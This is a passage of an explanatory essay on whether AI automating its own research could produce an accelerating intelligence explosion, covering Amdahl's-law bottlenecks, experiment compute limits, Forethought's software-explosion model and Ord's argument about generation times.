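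Hall did see a way for a faster mind to overcome this. Individual people reach limits in what they can learn, but the scientific community doesn't seem to. A machine with human-level intelligence could imitate a community of scientists, and so might keep improving where a single mind would get stuck. On this argument, speed matters very little until a mind can do science, but a great deal after that.

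Chess programs are one of the few cases with decades of data. In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted their ratings since the 1980s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially, but the ratings had risen in almost a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were similar, and a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence. Each tenfold increase in intelligence would then add only a fixed amount to the rate, and over a time T intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but said nobody could know for sure.

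The straight line depends on the scale, though. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So as the chess programs' Elo ratings rose linearly, their odds of winning grew exponentially.

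A hundredfold speedup might add 660 points to Luu's Azul program, which would multiply its odds of winning by about 46. Neither number measures how much better the program would be at improving itself, because playing Azul well doesn't help anyone write Azul programs.

Language models provide evidence from a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's gains from longer reasoning show that extra thinking time can make models more capable, but the models first had to learn to use that time well. Running GPT-4 faster would not have had the same effect. Forethought's researchers also suspect that the returns from reasoning time and similar techniques may diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same.

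### AI research as a process with stages

If the optimiser is an AI company, thinking is only part of its work. Its researchers choose experiments, write code, wait for results, collect data and manage training runs. Amdahl's law applies to this work as it does to a program.

Steve Newman made this argument about *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by a group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The group estimated how long people would take to reach several milestones without AI's help, then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up the research. According to Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the median estimates add up to well over a century of human work, which AI would compress into a few years. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to the assumed speedups, supposing that AI does everything else instantly.

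| AI available | Assumed speedup of AI research | Largest share of the work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 times | 0.05% |

Newman doubted that so little would be left over. AI might do 190 of 200 research activities far better than people, but if it hardly helped with the other ten and they made up 1% of the work, research could become at most 100 times faster.

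The forecasters had already replied to a simpler version of this objection. They argued that even if researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI can't speed that up at all, AI could still more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments. The reply is correct, because Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, and choosing better experiments reduces the work needed. Newman answered that research has many parts, and that better choices in one can't make up for every bottleneck elsewhere.

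Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a stronger reply based on the definitions. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the best people at whatever task would otherwise hold the work back, and the forecasters also assumed that such AIs would work 30 times faster than people. If they were only as good as people at Newman's last 1%, they would still finish it 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 times to 3,000. Newman objected that speed doesn't help with tasks an AI does badly, since a huge number of fast AIs that choose poor experiments may be worth very little. But an AI that chose poor experiments wouldn't meet the definition of a superhuman researcher.

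In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and argued instead that bottlenecks affect how long it takes to reach the milestones. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at nearly everything, people have to build the first one without such an AI to help. Newman still found the largest speedups hard to believe, but admitted this might be a failure of intuition. Lifland expected AI's abilities to be more even than Newman did, partly because long coding projects contain many vague tasks that are as hard to check as those in other fields.

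The economist Benjamin Jones identifies similar factors in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In Jones's model, the effect of AI on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Experiments and limits on parallel work

The replies to Newman left one bottleneck, computing power, that a more capable AI wouldn't automatically remove. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a company has a limited number of chips, so if it had a thousand times as many researchers, each would have a thousandth of the computing power.

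Better judgement could save some of the computing power that research needs. One of Newman's critics guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same computing power as the median one. If that pattern continued beyond the human range, an AI whose lead over the best employee was twice the best employee's lead over the median would get 100 times as much as the best employee. This estimate rests on an impression of how people differ and a long extrapolation from it. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40% more slowly, which suggests that they could work around much of a shortage.

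Some experiments also have to wait for others. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks whether ten researchers or ten million work on it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters usually leave this out. They ask how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research. Epoch AI also asks how quickly better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once.

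If the number of researchers who can work together grows as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it grows more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology they are improving, progress can still accelerate indefinitely, but the acceleration starts later. If it grows more slowly than the technology, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Because AI researchers can share code and results instantly, replacing people with AI could greatly increase the number who can work together, but only once. How fast that number would grow afterwards is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied.

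### Forethought's model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper, quantifies the loop. Its model starts when AI can first do all of a company's AI research. The company has 30 equally able AIs in place of each human researcher, and each AI thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much thinking. The number of chips stays fixed.

Let S be the level of software, L the amount of thinking and C the computing power for experiments. Leaving out the constants, the equations are

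research input R = L^α × C^(1−α)

rate of improvement in S = R^λ × S^(1−β)

L grows in proportion to S, because better software lets the same chips do more thinking. The number α sets how much thinking matters relative to experiments, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for improvements getting harder to find. The middle estimates are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β.

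With C fixed, each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. For the middle estimates this is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, so each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. If β were 0.35 instead of 0.25, each doubling would take about 4% longer than the last, and progress would slow down. Forethought's researchers combine the three numbers into r = λα/β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. For the middle estimates, r is 1.2.

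The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. The researchers making the estimate raised this to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because the measurement left out improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 1.2, because the supply of chips would no longer grow and because returns would probably worsen over time. Several of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the evidence can't settle whether the loop speeds up. The researchers use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and think there is about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate at first.

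They also assume that software has a limit, between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point, and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With the middle estimate of 11 factors of ten, progress therefore stops accelerating once training is about 70 times as efficient, and keeps slowing from then on. The limit is one of the least certain parts of the model. It comes from comparing AI training with how people learn, then guessing how far learning could improve on the human brain.

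| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A hundredfold gain is well within the model's range, but it depends only slightly on compounding. The researchers count a year of recent AI progress as a tenfold gain in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and attribute half of that progress to software. At the recent rate, a hundredfold gain from software alone would therefore take four years. They expect full automation to make software progress about 8 times faster from the start, so the same gain would take six months even without further acceleration. Their range for this initial speedup is 2 to 32 times, so the gain could take anywhere from two years to a month and a half.

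The initial speedup depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. With the middle estimates, 900 times as much thinking makes research about 15 times faster, even without more computing power. By Amdahl's law, if experiments took half the time and nothing could shorten them or reduce their number, research could never become more than twice as fast. Forethought's equation has no such limit, because in it more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, though less and less efficiently. The truth is probably in between, but it is uncertain. When the researchers asked five AI researchers how much faster AI progress as a whole would become, the answers ranged from 2 to 20 times.

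### Shorter and shorter rounds

In models like Forethought's, if r stays above 1, the level of software becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen, but some forecasters treat it as a sign of how explosive the process could be. Ord shows that the result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

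If every round takes at least a month, an AI can complete at most 12 rounds in a year. Each round can multiply its ability only by a finite amount, so its ability at the end of the year is also finite, however large the multiples are. To reach infinite ability by a definite date, the AI would have to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would still grow without limit.

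When the rounds do shorten quickly enough, the size of each gain hardly matters. Even adding the same fixed amount each round makes the speed infinite in a finite time. Ord's example is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AIs double the speed of computers and so double their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

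Whether the speed-up would become infinite doesn't matter much for reaching a factor of 100. Seven doublings give a factor of 128, and the table shows how long they take if the first doubling takes two years in every case.

| How the rounds change | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Every round takes two years | 14 years |
| Thinking takes half of the first round and gets faster, but waiting doesn't | 9 years |
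| Rounds halve, but none can take less than three months | 4.5 years |
| Rounds keep halving | Just under 4 years |

A three-month minimum rules out infinite growth but delays reaching a factor of 128 by only about six months, because the first two rounds take up most of the time. A fixed wait in every round makes a much larger difference. In the second row, each round includes a year for something like building a chip factory, and after the first few rounds that year is nearly the whole round.

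Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that organises its work and gives it tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortens generation times, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

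Ord also points out that many recent models describe an explosion in efficiency rather than intelligence. In these models, AI can already do research as well as a person, and the gains come from running more such researchers on the same chips. This approach avoids having to measure intelligence, but it may understate what could happen, since an AI could also work on becoming smarter. A hundredfold gain in such a model means a hundred times as much human-level work, which may or may not lead to a more able mind.

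### Looking for compounding in real measurements

If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential, but Ord shows that it would never reach infinity at a definite date. Measurements over a limited period also can't show whether growth will run away, because the returns could improve or worsen later. Forethought's middle estimate for r is near the threshold, where a small measurement error completely changes the prediction.

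Existing results show only parts of the loop. ForgeKernel improved its own earlier kernels, but the faster kernels did not make the agents better at writing kernels, so the same optimiser was repeatedly optimising the same thing. The effort behind each nanoGPT record has been steady, which suggests that improvements don't always quickly become harder to find. But people did most of that work, and training a tiny model faster did not make them smarter.

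Anthropic's test with small-scale training code comes closer, because the task stayed the same while the optimiser, Claude, got much better at it. The test doesn't show how much of that improvement came from Claude's own work on its successors and how much from Anthropic's researchers and additional computing power. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company expects Claude to find ways to save computation entirely by itself, and expects their number to grow faster and faster. For growth to accelerate, each saving would also have to remain large enough to matter.

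Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Newman would like to know what share of research tasks AI speeds up by 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times, and whether that share is growing. A company could also try Yudkowsky's test on itself by giving its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, then comparing how quickly the teams find improvements for the next model.
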